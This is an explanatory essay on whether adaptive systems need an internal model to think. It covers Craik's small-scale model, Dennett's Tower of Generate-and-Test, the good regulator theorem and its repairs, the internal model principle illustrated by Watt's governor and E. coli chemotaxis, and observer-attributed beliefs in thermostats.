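# Adaptive systems and thinking systems: does thinking require an internal model?

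## The claim that thinking needs an internal model

An adaptive system is one whose behaviour or structure comes to suit its environment, by whatever process. A thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature, bacteria drift toward food, a species changes over generations until its members can cope with a colder climate, and a dog learns which tricks earn treats. Thinking also adapts a creature to its surroundings, often much faster than these processes. Philosophers, psychologists and engineers have argued for decades about whether thinking is just another process of the same kind.

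Many researchers argue that an adaptive system doesn't think unless it has an internal model, meaning something inside it that represents its environment and can be wrong about it, and uses that model to try out actions before taking them. Others reply that good behaviour doesn't require a model, or that "having a model" is only a way of describing a system from outside. The disagreement matters to people who build AI agents, because they have to decide whether to build a model in, hope that training will produce one, or do without.

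### A lock with ten switches

Suppose a lock has ten switches, each of which can be up or down, and only one setting opens it. Each switch doubles the number of possible settings, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

Someone who knows nothing else about the lock can only use random trial and error, trying one setting after another. If they never repeat a setting, the right one is equally likely to come up on any of the 1,024 tries, so the average number of tries is (1 + 1,024) / 2 = 512.5.

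Suppose the lock also has a small display that shows, after each try, how many switches are in the right position. The solver starts with any setting and flips one switch at a time. If the number goes up, the solver leaves the switch there. If it goes down, the solver flips the switch back while flipping the next one, so this takes no extra try. The lock opens by the eleventh try, because the solver needs one try for the starting setting and at most one for each switch. This is guided trial and error. The solver still doesn't know how the lock works, and all the improvement comes from the display.

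Finally, a solver who is given the wiring diagram reasons from a model. They trace each wire, note which position of each switch closes the circuit, set all ten switches and open the lock on the first try.

Besides saving time, the diagram helps the solver with new goals. Suppose the same panel also rings a bell, and the solver now wants the bell to ring while the lock stays shut. Someone who has only found the opening setting has to start searching again, while someone with the diagram can work out the answer without touching a switch. But the diagram doesn't necessarily remove trial and error. A solver who can't read the answer off it might pencil in one setting after another and follow the current each time, until it reaches the bolt. This is the same random search done on paper, where mistakes have little consequence.

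In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, compared human problem solving to opening a safe. The safe has ten dials with a hundred positions each, so a blind search would take about fifty billion billion tries on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct position, about five hundred tries are enough. Simon thought that proving a theorem or choosing a chess move is a search of this kind, in which signs of progress serve as the clicks and past experience suggests where to look first. He concluded that human problem solving, even at its most insightful, is "nothing more than varying mixtures of trial and error and selectivity."

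Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains programs by reward, make a related distinction between model-free and model-based learning. In both, the program learns a policy, a rule for picking an action in each situation. A model-free learner learns which actions have led to reward and favours those. A model-based learner learns what actions lead to, often written as a probability p(next state | state, action), and computes the best action from that. A simple model-free learner facing the lock would need a separate score for each of the 1,024 settings. A model-based learner could manage with ten facts, one per switch, provided that the switches work independently. But these labels describe how a program learns, not what it contains after learning. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, cite navigation agents that learned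 without an explicit model and still appear to have developed internal maps.

### Craik's small-scale model

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik gave the classic statement of the view that thought works by modelling. He began with prediction, which he took to be one of the most basic powers of thought, and split it into three steps. In translation, a person turns some outside process into words, numbers or other symbols. In inference, they derive new symbols from these. In retranslation, they turn the new symbols back into outside events, or at least recognise that events match them.

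An engineer designing a bridge, for example, turns the expected load into numbers, calculates how thick the girders must be, and has a crew build to that thickness. The result is close to what the engineer would have learned by building bridges haphazardly and running trains over them, even though there was never a bridge in the engineer's head.

Craik pointed out that machines can do this too. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, an arrangement of pulleys on levers, adds together oscillations of different frequencies to reproduce the rise and fall of the sea at a given place. It looks nothing like a tide, but Craik considered it a model because it has a similar "relation-structure", meaning that it works the same way as the tide in the respects that matter. People use models because they are convenient. The designers of the liner *Queen Mary* tested a small hull in a tank because this was cheaper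 than testing full-sized ships, and Craik proposed that nervous systems model the world for the same reason.

From this he drew his most quoted conclusion, that an organism that carries a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions in its head can compare alternatives, pick the best, and react to dangers before they arrive. He thought animals do this too, on a more restricted scale.

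Craik offered this as a hypothesis. He allowed that the mind might also work in other ways, and he called the physiological evidence scanty. His definition of a model is also broad. He noted that a draining pool and the discharge of a cat's electrified fur run in parallel, so by shared structure alone each would count as a model of the other. But the pool isn't thinking about the cat, because nothing translates the state of the fur into the pool or uses the result. On Craik's full account, thinking depends on how a system uses a structure as well as on whether the structure matches something.

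### What "world model" means in different fields

Since Craik's time the phrases "internal model" and "world model" have spread through several fields, and they don't always mean the same thing. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, say it is unclear whether cognitive scientists and control engineers mean the same kind of mathematical object.

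Control engineers study regulators, which are devices or organisms that keep some quantity within bounds despite disturbances. Their internal model principle holds that, under suitable assumptions, a controller that can counteract a class of disturbances contains a model of whatever causes them. To cancel a steady hum, something in the controller has to hum along at the same frequency. Baltieri and colleagues give a precise definition. For systems that run without outside input, a simpler system M models a system X if there is a map m, from the states of X onto the states of M, such that

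m(next state of x) = next state of m(x).

In other words, simplifying and then letting time pass gives the same answer as letting time pass and then simplifying. This definition doesn't involve imagining or choosing an action.

In psychology and neuroscience, an internal model is usually closer to Craik's idea of something in the brain that supports perception, movement and reasoning. Many researchers describe it as a set of probabilistic beliefs about hidden causes, which the brain revises as evidence comes in.

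Meanings vary most widely in machine learning. In model-based reinforcement learning, a world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. But developers also use the name for programs that generate realistic video without representing actions. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, found no universally accepted definition and proposed distinguishing predictive world models, which forecast the results of actions, from generative world simulators, which produce realistic sights and sounds without necessarily allowing control. This inconsistent usage makes results hard to compare. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) observes that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its pictures look, while a reinforcement learning researcher asks whether it helps an agent do its job.

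Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines a world model broadly, as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making, and adds that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one. Li and colleagues use a stricter definition. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose camera feeds a neural network. A person can look at the room and mark the robot's position on a floor plan, and a simple formula can calculate the position from the network's internal activity. If the two positions agree, the network contains a model of the robot's position by their definition. The formula has to be simple because a complicated one might work out the position itself.

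Li and colleagues' definition requires only a representation of the current state, not the ability to simulate actions. Good performance isn't enough to meet it. A program could predict every position in a game of tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, but they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

### A four-step scale

The phrase "internal model" covers so much that finer labels help. The following four-step scale is a working tool made for this report, not a standard one.

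- A *fitted response* is a structure that suits the environment although no inner state stands for anything in it. A doorstop is an example, and so is a fixed reflex. A doorstop can slip on a polished floor, but it can't be mistaken about the floor.
- A *tracking state* is an inner state that changes as some feature of the environment changes, like a thermostat's reading. It can be wrong: a candle under the thermostat will make it read warm in a cold room.
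- A *simulator* is an inner structure that can yield what would happen after an action, including an action that the system has never taken. The wiring diagram becomes one in the hands, or the head, of someone who can trace it.
- A *self-model* is a simulator that includes the system's own body, abilities or likely behaviour. A solver who knows that they can't reach the top switch, or that they tend to misread diagrams, will plan differently from one who doesn't.

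The step from tracking state to simulating roughly matches Li and colleagues' distinction between representing a state and representing the effects of actions. Chu and colleagues use a three-level scale. A predictor learns single steps, a simulator chains them so that an agent can compare sequences of actions, and an evolver revises its own model when the predictions keep failing. Their scale doesn't include a self-model, and the four-step scale doesn't cover whether a system can repair its model.

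Chu and colleagues also stress that one system can work at different levels at different moments, and this is true of the scale here too. A person planning a journey still has a knee-jerk reflex. A higher step is not always better, since a doorstop does its job well. The scale also does not settle where thinking begins, which is the point in dispute.

### Dennett's tower

The best-known classification of adaptive and thinking systems is the Tower of Generate-and-Test, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett described in *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994). On every floor of the tower, one process produces candidates and another weeds them out, but the floors differ in what the candidates are and where the testing happens.

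Darwinian creatures are at the lowest level. Mutation and the reshuffling of genes produce varied organisms, and those with designs better suited to their environment survive. Some of these organisms can also change during their lifetimes. Dennett named them Skinnerian creatures, after B. F. Skinner, a psychologist who studied learning by reward. They try one action after another and repeat whatever their inborn sense of reward favours. This works well as long as no early mistake is fatal.

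Popperian creatures avoid that problem by rejecting bad options before acting on them. They are named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who remarked that this lets our hypotheses die in our place. Gregorian creatures, on the floor above, are named after the psychologist Richard Gregory and stock their minds with tools that others have designed. Gregory's example was a pair of scissors, which makes its user more capable because of the thought that went into its design. Words are the most important tools. Dennett put science at the top, as trial and error done deliberately and in public so that others can help correct the mistakes.

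Craik's small-scale model belongs on the Popperian floor of Dennett's tower. Dennett argued that when a creature tests an action without performing it, the feedback must come from an "inner environment" that holds a lot of information about the outer one. He saw no alternative short of magic. But he warned against picturing a miniature copy of the world, with a toy stove in the head that would burn the toy finger touching it. He required the information to be there but left open what form it takes.

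He also quoted John Holland, a pioneer of evolutionary algorithms, who said that a creature with such an internal model can avoid a disaster it has never experienced. It can also make "stage-setting" moves, which bring no immediate gain but prepare for something better later. A learner that only repeats what has worked before has trouble with both.

Much of the evidence about whether a creature thinks, and so which floor of Dennett's tower it belongs on, comes from novel situations, where neither past rewards nor inherited responses single out the right action. Dennett's favourite evidence came from beavers, whose dams look like the work of an engineer. Beavers hate the sound of running water, and when the researcher Lars Wilsson played recordings of it, they plastered the loudspeakers with mud. Inherited behaviour of this sort works very well in the surroundings that shaped it, but an unusual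 situation shows how little understanding is behind it.

Dennett called the tower "outrageously oversimplified", and Peter Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, complains that Dennett sometimes classed creatures as Popperian too easily. The tower sorts systems by where the testing happens, while the four-step scale sorts them by what they hold. A Skinnerian creature may have any number of tracking states, and only the Popperian floor seems to require a simulator.

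### The main answers

Craik's successors hold that thinking needs a simulator. *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025), which presents a neural network and tests it on mazes, says that a world model is arguably a prerequisite for sophisticated intelligence and that an agent without one could only react. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defends a similar position by contrasting how slowly natural selection works with how quickly humans invent.

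Simon and Dennett answer that thinking is itself internal trial and error. The psychologist Donald Campbell went further, claiming that blind variation and selective retention lie behind every genuine increase in knowledge. *Without Miracles*, a book on selection theories of knowledge, quotes this claim but concedes that some versions of it are true by definition, so no evidence could count against them.

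These two answers can both be right about the same person, because internal trials have to be run on something, and a simulator provides that. A solver who reads each switch's position off the wiring diagram is a harder case. They generate no wrong candidates, so it's not obvious what the trial and error consists of. Simon would reply that previous experience can eliminate the search. That seems fair, but it means the trials happened in the past, and what the solver is doing now looks a lot like plain inference.

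Another camp holds that intelligence does not need models. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is its best-known member, and researchers in artificial life have built many simple agents that do their tasks with no apparent internal model.

The remaining answer is that whether a system has a model depends on how an observer describes it. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025) that whenever an agent succeeds at regulating something, an observer can consistently interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as its sensors respond. The model, they write, is "imposed on it from outside." Different observers may attribute different beliefs to the same machine, and the beliefs may be trivial. However, they don't think an observer can attribute just any beliefs, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible really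 exist in the system's behaviour.

If that is right, whether a thermostat contains a model depends on how somebody decides to look at it. The methods that Li and colleagues favour suggest otherwise. A researcher can alter the internal state that supposedly represents the robot's position and watch whether the robot moves as if it were somewhere else. If it does, that is good evidence that the state serves as a model inside the machine, although somebody still had to decide to look for a floor plan.

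## Governors, thermostats and bacteria: does every good controller contain a model?

Many regulators are simple enough for engineers to know every part of them. They are good cases for the dispute over internal models because anyone who thinks a regulator contains a model should be able to point to it. Philosophers have argued most about the centrifugal governor, which James Watt adapted from windmills in the 1780s to keep steam engines running at a steady speed.

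### Watt's governor

A steam engine drives a heavy flywheel, which powers the machines in a factory. The wheel slows down when workers start more machines and speeds up when they stop some. Watt's governor counteracts this by adjusting the steam supply. The flywheel turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at its end. The faster the spindle turns, the further the balls swing outwards and the higher the arms rise. A linkage from the arms closes the steam valve as they rise and opens it as they fall, so the engine gets less steam when the wheel runs too fast and more when it runs too slowly.

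James Clerk Maxwell worked out the mathematics in 1868. Let φ be the angle between the arms and the spindle, ω the engine's speed, n the gearing between engine and spindle, l the length of the arms, g the strength of gravity and r the friction at the hinges. Then

d²φ/dt² = (nω)² cos φ sin φ − (g/l) sin φ − r dφ/dt.

The three terms are the outward pull of the spin, the pull of gravity on the balls, and friction. Once the arms settle at a constant angle, the equation reduces to cos φ = g/(l n²ω²). With arms 30 centimetres long, a spindle turning 67 times a minute holds them at about 48 degrees, and one turning 76 times a minute holds them at about 59 degrees.

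In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder compared Watt's governor with an imaginary computational one. The computational governor would measure the flywheel's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to move the valve, move it, and start again. Each step would need symbols that represent speed, steam pressure and so on. Watt's governor does the same job without these steps. Van Gelder suggested that minds might work more like Watt's governor, with brain, body and surroundings continuously changing one another without representations.

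Van Gelder thought the obvious objection, that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed, was misleading. Engineers explain the governor without mentioning representations, so the word seems to add nothing. He also pointed out that the angle corresponds neatly to the speed only once the arms have settled. While the load is changing, the angle affects the speed as much as the speed affects the angle, and he thought the idea of representation too simple to capture this.

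The philosopher William Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, defended the objection. He held that a representation involves something represented, something that stands in for it, and a user. In the governor, the arm angle stands in for the speed, and the valve uses it. An explanation that describes one state standing in for another involves representation even if engineers don't use the word, and Bechtel thought van Gelder's own explanation did this. He also observed that the parts work on different physical principles. Steam pressure drives the wheel, centrifugal force lifts the arms, and a mechanical linkage moves the valve. The valve responds to the wheel's speed only through the arms.

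Bechtel's account also suggests an answer to the point about settling. He held that a representation must be able to misrepresent, and the delay is one way the arms can be wrong. For a moment after the load changes, they hang at an angle that suits the old speed, and the valve lets in the wrong amount of steam. This makes the arm angle a tracking state. It isn't a simulator, because nothing in the governor could predict the speed that would result from opening the valve fully. Bechtel didn't think the governor was a particularly interesting case of representation.

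### The world as its own model

Rodney Brooks reached a similar position to van Gelder's by building robots. Many earlier robots mapped the room with their sensors, planned a route on the map and only then moved, which made them slow and prone to errors when somebody moved a chair. In the 1980s Brooks and his group at MIT built robots from layers of simple behaviours that ran at the same time and connected sensors fairly directly to motors. One layer might steer the robot away from obstacles while another made it wander.

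One of these robots, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from people's desks. Its arm moved until a can was between the fingers, where the can interrupted an infrared beam. The hand closed on anything that interrupted the beam, without any message from the arm. Brooks's slogan was "the world is its own best model." The world is always up to date and leaves out no detail, so a robot that senses it often enough doesn't need to store a copy.

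This works well when the relevant facts are always there to be sensed, as the flywheel's speed is. It's less helpful with a can behind a closed door, or with the results of an action the robot hasn't taken yet. Looking at the panel of the lock with ten switches doesn't show which setting opens it. Brooks's robots are good evidence that competent behaviour often doesn't need a model, but they did tasks for which sensing was enough.

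### The good regulator theorem

If Brooks is right, a regulator can be designed without a model. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, set out to prove that a model is necessary. Roger Conant was an information engineer and W. Ross Ashby a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. They were interested in the brain as well as machines. Others had only suggested that the brain might model its environment, and Conant and Ashby thought a proof could found a "theoretical neurology".

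In their set-up, a system is in some state s, with a certain probability for each state, and a regulator responds with an action r. Together, s and r determine an outcome z, according to a fixed rule z = ψ(r, s). In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The system includes the movements of the bird and the gun, the regulator is whatever goes on in the hunter's brain, and the outcome is a hit or a miss.

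They measured how good a regulator is by the entropy of the outcomes,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of each outcome. Entropy measures unpredictability. It's zero if the outcome is always the same and one bit if the outcome is as uncertain as a fair coin toss. The best regulators make it as small as possible. One advantage is that entropy applies even to outcomes that people can only classify, such as the species of fish in a net. A drawback is that it ignores whether the outcome is desirable. Alfred Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, repeats the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F, which would get a perfect score.

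Suppose a house has a controller that can switch on a heater, do nothing, or switch on a fan. Cold, mild and hot days are equally likely, and the outcomes are as follows.

| Weather | Heater | Nothing | Fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | comfortable | chilly | chilly |
| Mild | stuffy | comfortable | comfortable |
| Hot | stuffy | stuffy | comfortable |

A controller that never acts produces all three outcomes equally often, so the entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Suppose instead that the controller does nothing on mild days, runs the fan on hot days, and on cold days tosses a coin to choose between running the heater and doing nothing. The house is then comfortable with probability 5/6 and chilly with probability 1/6, so the entropy is about 0.65 bits. If the controller always runs the heater on cold days, the house is always comfortable and the entropy is zero.

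The proof generalises this last improvement. If a regulator faced with the same state sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another, it could instead always produce, in that state, whichever of the two is more common overall. This would make the distribution of outcomes more lopsided, which always lowers the entropy. So a regulator that has minimised the entropy must produce a single outcome for each state.

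The regulator might still choose at random between actions that lead to the same outcome. On mild days, it could toss a coin between running the fan and doing nothing, and the house would be comfortable either way. Conant and Ashby called such randomness unnecessary complexity. Without it, the regulator takes exactly one action r in each system state s, so there is a mapping h with r = h(s). They counted the regulator as a model of the system because its actions are the system's states "seen through" this mapping.

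### Why the theorem proves less than its title

Conant and Ashby's proof covers only the simplest optimal regulators, although their title says "every good regulator". They acknowledged this, saying that optimal regulators that aren't models are merely more complex than necessary. The mathematician John Baez noted the gap in a 2016 blog post, and Virgo and colleagues make the same criticism.

Their notion of a model is also very weak. In the house example, a controller that uses the heater on cold days and the fan on all others is optimal and free of randomness, so it counts as a model of the weather, even though its actions don't distinguish mild days from hot ones. Imran Thobani gives a more extreme example in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*. He imagines a golf course sloped so that the ball always rolls into the hole, wherever the hole is and whatever the angle of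 the putter. The simplest optimal regulator then holds the putter at a fixed angle, say 63 degrees. The angle is a constant function of the hole's location, so by Conant and Ashby's definition the putter models the hole.

Conant and Ashby admitted that it might seem possible to make almost any assertion true, including the one in their title, by adjusting what "model" means. But they still concluded that their theorem had changed model-making "from optional to compulsory", and that conclusion requires a stronger definition of "model" than a mapping from states to actions.

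The proof also assumes that the regulator has exact information about the system's state. Real regulators have only their sensor readings, and many don't sense the disturbance at all. In the discussion under Harwood's article, Richard Kennaway objects that a room thermostat responds to the temperature of the room, which is the outcome, and doesn't sense the weather outside. The theorem's diagram has no loop from the outcome back to the regulator, so he thinks it leaves out every controller that senses what it controls. Harwood replies by redrawing the diagram for each moment, so that each temperature reading feeds into the next action. Kennaway rejects this because a thermostat works in continuous time.

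Conant and Ashby discussed regulators that react only to errors, and considered them primitive. In their example, when a cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but the blood has to cool first. When researchers blew ice-cold air past a cow with a thermometer in its brain, the temperature there rose without first falling, because nerves in the skin had detected the cold and triggered the heating. Conant and Ashby thought that higher organisms evolve towards this kind of control, which responds to a disturbance before it causes an error.

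But a controller that acts on causes has to take more into account. A heating system that sensed only the weather would have to allow for the walls' insulation, the heater's power, the warmth of the people in the room and much else. In line with Brooks's argument, Kennaway points out that a thermometer on the wall makes all this unnecessary, and that doubling the heater's power would hardly affect how well the thermostat works.

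### When a regulator does need a model

The AI researcher John Wentworth wrote in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the 1970 paper had what "may be the most misleading title and summary" he had seen in mathematics. He then repaired the theorem in two stages.

In the first, the regulator sees some evidence X instead of the state S itself. If it takes the best action given that evidence, and doesn't vary its behaviour needlessly, its action depends only on P(S | X), the probability of each state given the evidence. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, published in 2025, extends this to cases where the outcome is partly random. But it only shows that the regulator behaves as if it had first worked out the probabilities, which a lookup table from evidence to actions would also do.

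To show that the regulator must store something like a model, Wentworth adds a delay and a choice of tasks. Suppose the caretaker of a mountain hut looks at the evening sky and leaves a short note for a colleague who arrives the next morning and didn't see the sky. If the colleague only has to keep the hut comfortable, and the table above applies, the note need only be "heater" or "fan". But suppose guests may also ask the colleague to accept or refuse bets on the weather, at any odds. If two evening skies imply different chances of a cold day, the colleague should accept some bet after one sky and refuse it after the other, so the notes must differ. If two skies imply the same chances of every kind of weather, the best decisions are the same, and the shortest possible note won't distinguish them. The shortest possible notes therefore correspond one to one with the possible sets of probabilities.

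Wentworth's result requires a regulator that acts optimally, receives its information in stages, stores no more of it than it needs, and can face enough different tasks depending on the later information. Under these conditions, the stored information M is equivalent to the probabilities P(S | X), although it may encode them in any form.

This is a much better argument for models than the original theorem. It also explains why the wiring diagram in the lock example was most useful when the goal changed. But M holds a belief about the state of the system. The colleague also needs to know what the heater and the fan do, and the theorem doesn't specify where that knowledge is. M is therefore a rich tracking state rather than a simulator. A later theorem on general agents, discussed below with the Sokoban player, covers knowledge of the effects of actions.

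Giulio Ruffini's *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) changes the definition of a model instead. Let Δ be the number of bits by which switching on the regulator shortens the shortest program that generates the world's output. Ruffini proves that, given the output, the probability of any particular pair of world W and regulator R is at most a constant times 2^(M(W:R) − Δ), where M(W:R) is the information they share. Each bit by which the shared information falls short of Δ halves this bound. So if a regulator makes its world's output much simpler, the world and the regulator probably share a lot of structure.

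Sharing structure with something falls far short of modelling it in Craik's sense. A key shares much of its lock's structure because it is shaped to fit, but it isn't a model of the lock. Ruffini says explicitly that his definition doesn't require the regulator to contain a working copy of the world.

### Bacteria and the internal model principle

Control engineers do have a theorem that requires a working copy of something. It concerns a flaw in devices like Watt's governor, which doesn't hold an engine's speed constant. A heavier load needs a wider valve opening, but the valve opens wider only if the governor's arms hang lower, and they hang lower only if the wheel turns more slowly. So the engine runs a little slow for as long as the extra load lasts.

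Engineers fix this with an integrator, a component that adds up the error over time. While any error remains, the total keeps growing and the controller pushes harder. When the error reaches zero, the total stays where it is, and the controller keeps pushing just hard enough to offset the load. Conant and Ashby held that some error must remain in any regulator that reacts to errors. This is true just after the load changes, but an integrator removes the lasting error.

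Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved in 1976 that, for linear systems, a component of this kind is unavoidable in a controller that works from errors and must cancel a class of disturbances completely, even when the properties of the machine vary somewhat. This result is the internal model principle, and the model is a copy of the process that generates the disturbances. A constant disturbance is generated by the rule "the next value equals the present value", and an integrator that receives no error follows the same rule. Harwood remarks in *The Internal Model Principle* that every word in the usual statement of the principle needs a footnote. According to Ruffini, the principle has no complete equivalent for nonlinear systems without further assumptions.

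The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* contains an integrator. It swims by rotating several thin filaments called flagella. When their motors all turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle and the cell swims fairly straight for about a second, in what biologists call a run. When some motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart, and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second before setting off in a random new direction. To find food, the cell compares the current concentration of a nutrient with that of a few seconds earlier. If the concentration is rising, the cell tumbles less often, so runs in good directions last longer.

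If experimenters suddenly add a nutrient such as aspartate throughout the liquid, the bacteria almost stop tumbling. Over the next few minutes the tumbling rate returns to its baseline, although the aspartate is still there. This happens over a wide range of concentrations and lets the cell detect further changes instead of getting stuck at one extreme.

The mechanism depends on receptors on the cell's surface. Active receptors trigger tumbling, and nutrients make them less active. One enzyme attaches small chemical tags, methyl groups, to the receptors, which makes them more active again. Another enzyme removes the tags, but mainly from active receptors. In a simplified version, the level of methylation m changes at the rate

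dm/dt = a − bA,

where A is the receptors' activity and a and b are constants. Methylation stops changing only when A = a/b. This value doesn't depend on the amount of nutrient, so the activity always returns to it.

Yi, Huang, Simon and Doyle showed in 2000 that bacterial chemotaxis uses integral feedback (this is the biologist Melvin Simon, not Herbert Simon). The methylation level adds up the gap between current and resting activity over time, just as an engineer's integrator adds up errors. The four researchers also argued that a cell needs this kind of feedback to return so exactly to its baseline even when the amounts of its enzymes vary.

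As a toy calculation, let the activity be A = m − L, where L is the nutrient level, and let the resting activity be 0.5. At each step, m changes by half the gap between A and 0.5. The bacterium starts with no nutrient and m = 0.5. When L jumps to 0.3, the activity drops to 0.2. It then climbs to 0.35, 0.425 and 0.4625, approaching 0.5. Meanwhile, m approaches 0.8, a rise of 0.3 that matches the rise in L.

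By the engineers' definition, the bacterium contains a model of a constant signal. A steady nutrient level follows the rule "stay the same". The methylation level follows the same rule once it has settled, and it settles at a different value for each nutrient level. This match also meets the condition Baltieri and colleagues set for a model.

A better model would hurt the bacterium. Suppose the nutrient level in the toy calculation rises by 0.05 at every step, as it might for a cell swimming towards food. The methylation level then keeps rising too but never catches up, because an integrator can't cancel a steady rise. The activity stays at 0.4 instead of returning to 0.5, so the cell keeps tumbling less than usual and continues towards the food. A controller that also contained a model of steady rises could cancel the rise, and the bacterium would lose the signal that it was swimming the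 right way.

The same definition applies to Kennaway's appliances. He notes that precision temperature controllers sense only the temperature, and he finds no sign of a model in them. But these are usually PID controllers, which respond to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. An integrator computes the accumulated total, so engineers who follow Francis and Wonham would say that it models constant disturbances, such as the heat lost through an open window. Kennaway and these engineers would agree about how the device works, but not about whether to call part of it a model.

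Thobani argues that the engineers' definition is too permissive. One of his examples is a bicycle with a suspension spring, ridden over gradually flattening ground. Each height of the ground compresses the spring to a particular length, so the changes in the spring mirror the changes in the ground. But the ground causes each change at the moment it happens, and nobody could run the spring by itself to predict the bumps ahead.

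A stricter definition could require the controller to run independently of its surroundings, but Thobani doesn't think this would be enough. He imagines a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. The rock contains a natural clock, such as a regular pattern of radiation. A high first wave throws the rock far up the beach, while a low one drags it to the seabed. One could then work out the height of every later wave from the rock's location and clock, and with suitable grouping the rock's states match the waves. But nothing uses this match, and Thobani suggests that a genuine model must make predictions that an agent can use to guide its behaviour.

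The bacterium passes part of this test, because its methylation level affects how often it tumbles. But it can't use that level to simulate what it would meet if it swam left. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth says biologists always describe *E. coli* as gathering information, keeping an internal model and making decisions, while the mathematical models they write for it are just simple dynamical systems.

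### Beliefs that an observer attributes

The theorem of Virgo and colleagues explains how both descriptions can be correct. It starts from an agent with a set of internal states X and an environment with a set of states Y. The agent's current state determines its action, and its state and sensor reading together determine its next state. The agent's action and the environment's current state determine the environment's next state and the next sensor reading. All of this is deterministic and happens in discrete steps.

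An observer then chooses a good set G, which contains the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. Because G covers both states, the same definition applies to a thermostat that regulates a room and an animal that regulates its own temperature.

Success also depends on where the system starts. Virgo and colleagues therefore look for a forward-closed set, a set of combinations that the system never leaves once inside. If G contains a non-empty forward-closed set R, the agent is a good regulator, because it will succeed forever if the system starts in R.

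A thermostat with two states, on and off, is an example. The room warms by one degree per step when the thermostat is on and cools by one degree per step when it's off. The thermostat switches off at 21 degrees or more, switches on at 19 or less, and otherwise stays as it is. The observer counts 19 to 21 degrees as good. Starting at 19 degrees with the thermostat on, the room warms to 20 and then 21, the thermostat switches off, the room cools to 20 and then 19, and the thermostat switches on again. The forward-closed set R therefore contains four combinations: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. The combination "on at 21" is in the good set but not in R, because the room would be at 22 one step later.

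The belief map assigns to each state of the agent all the environment states that occur with it in R:

ψ(x) = all y such that (x, y) is in R.

The observer interprets the thermostat as believing that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees when the heating is on, and at 20 or 21 when it is off.

These beliefs have to change in a reasonable way as new readings come in. Suppose a person believes the room is at 19 or 20 and the heating is on. One step later, the room must be at 20 or 21. If the thermometer reads 21, the person knows it's 21. The thermostat has switched off by then, so the belief assigned to it is "20 or 21", which is vaguer but still true. Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget information like this, as long as it never rules out a state that might be the real one. The belief map meets this condition in every case.

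Their main theorem states that an agent is a good regulator, with good set G and forward-closed set R, if and only if an observer can interpret it in this way as having beliefs that update consistently and always imply that its goal is met. The proof pairs each condition on R with a condition on the beliefs. The beliefs update consistently exactly when R is forward-closed, the agent has a state with non-contradictory beliefs exactly when R isn't empty, and the beliefs always imply that the goal is met exactly when R lies inside G. Unlike the earlier result of Baltieri and colleagues, the theorem doesn't require the agent to observe its environment fully.

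This is why Virgo and colleagues think the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent. Suppose another observer of the same thermostat counts anything from 17 to 23 degrees as good and picks the largest possible forward-closed set. When the thermostat is on, its "belief" is now that the room is between 17 and 22 degrees, though the device hasn't changed. The observer also decides where the agent ends and its environment begins. In the example above, the observer reasoned about how the room warms up, while the thermostat only flipped a switch.

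The theorem applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so the theorem gives it a single, unchanging belief, something like "the door is in one of the positions that count as open". Virgo and colleagues call this a trivial model and see no reason to take it seriously. Their example at the other extreme is a detective who looks for clues, questions witnesses and rules out suspects. The beliefs that the theorem assigns to the detective would change with each discovery and reflect what the detective really knows. They suggest that the difference is how closely an agent's internal state is intertwined with its environment, but they don't yet have a measure of this.

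Because trivial models are allowed, Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's practical conclusion that designers must always start by building a model. Having a model in this sense just means regulating well, so the theorem can't explain why a regulator succeeds. The theorem would also hold in a world that contained only doorstops, so it is no evidence that thinking needs a model.

The observer's choices might also matter less than they seem to. Virgo and colleagues mention that one could study every way to divide a system into agent and environment, together with every possible goal, or score some interpretations as better than others. A biologist might also argue that one goal is more fundamental than the rest, because an organism has to keep itself in existence. That would give the bacterium a good set that no observer had to choose, which seems a promising way to distinguish bacteria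 from doorstops. It wouldn't help much with the thermostat, which doesn't have to keep itself in existence.

### Controllers on the four-step scale

The doorstop and the fixed putter are fitted responses. The governor, the thermostat and the bacterium all have tracking states, since their inner states can be out of date or mistaken. For a few minutes after a sudden change in the nutrient level, the bacterium's methylation still reflects the old level. None of them has a simulator. The internal model principle requires a copy of the process behind a disturbance, but the bacterium's copy can only "predict" that nothing will change, and it contains nothing about the effects of the bacterium's own actions.

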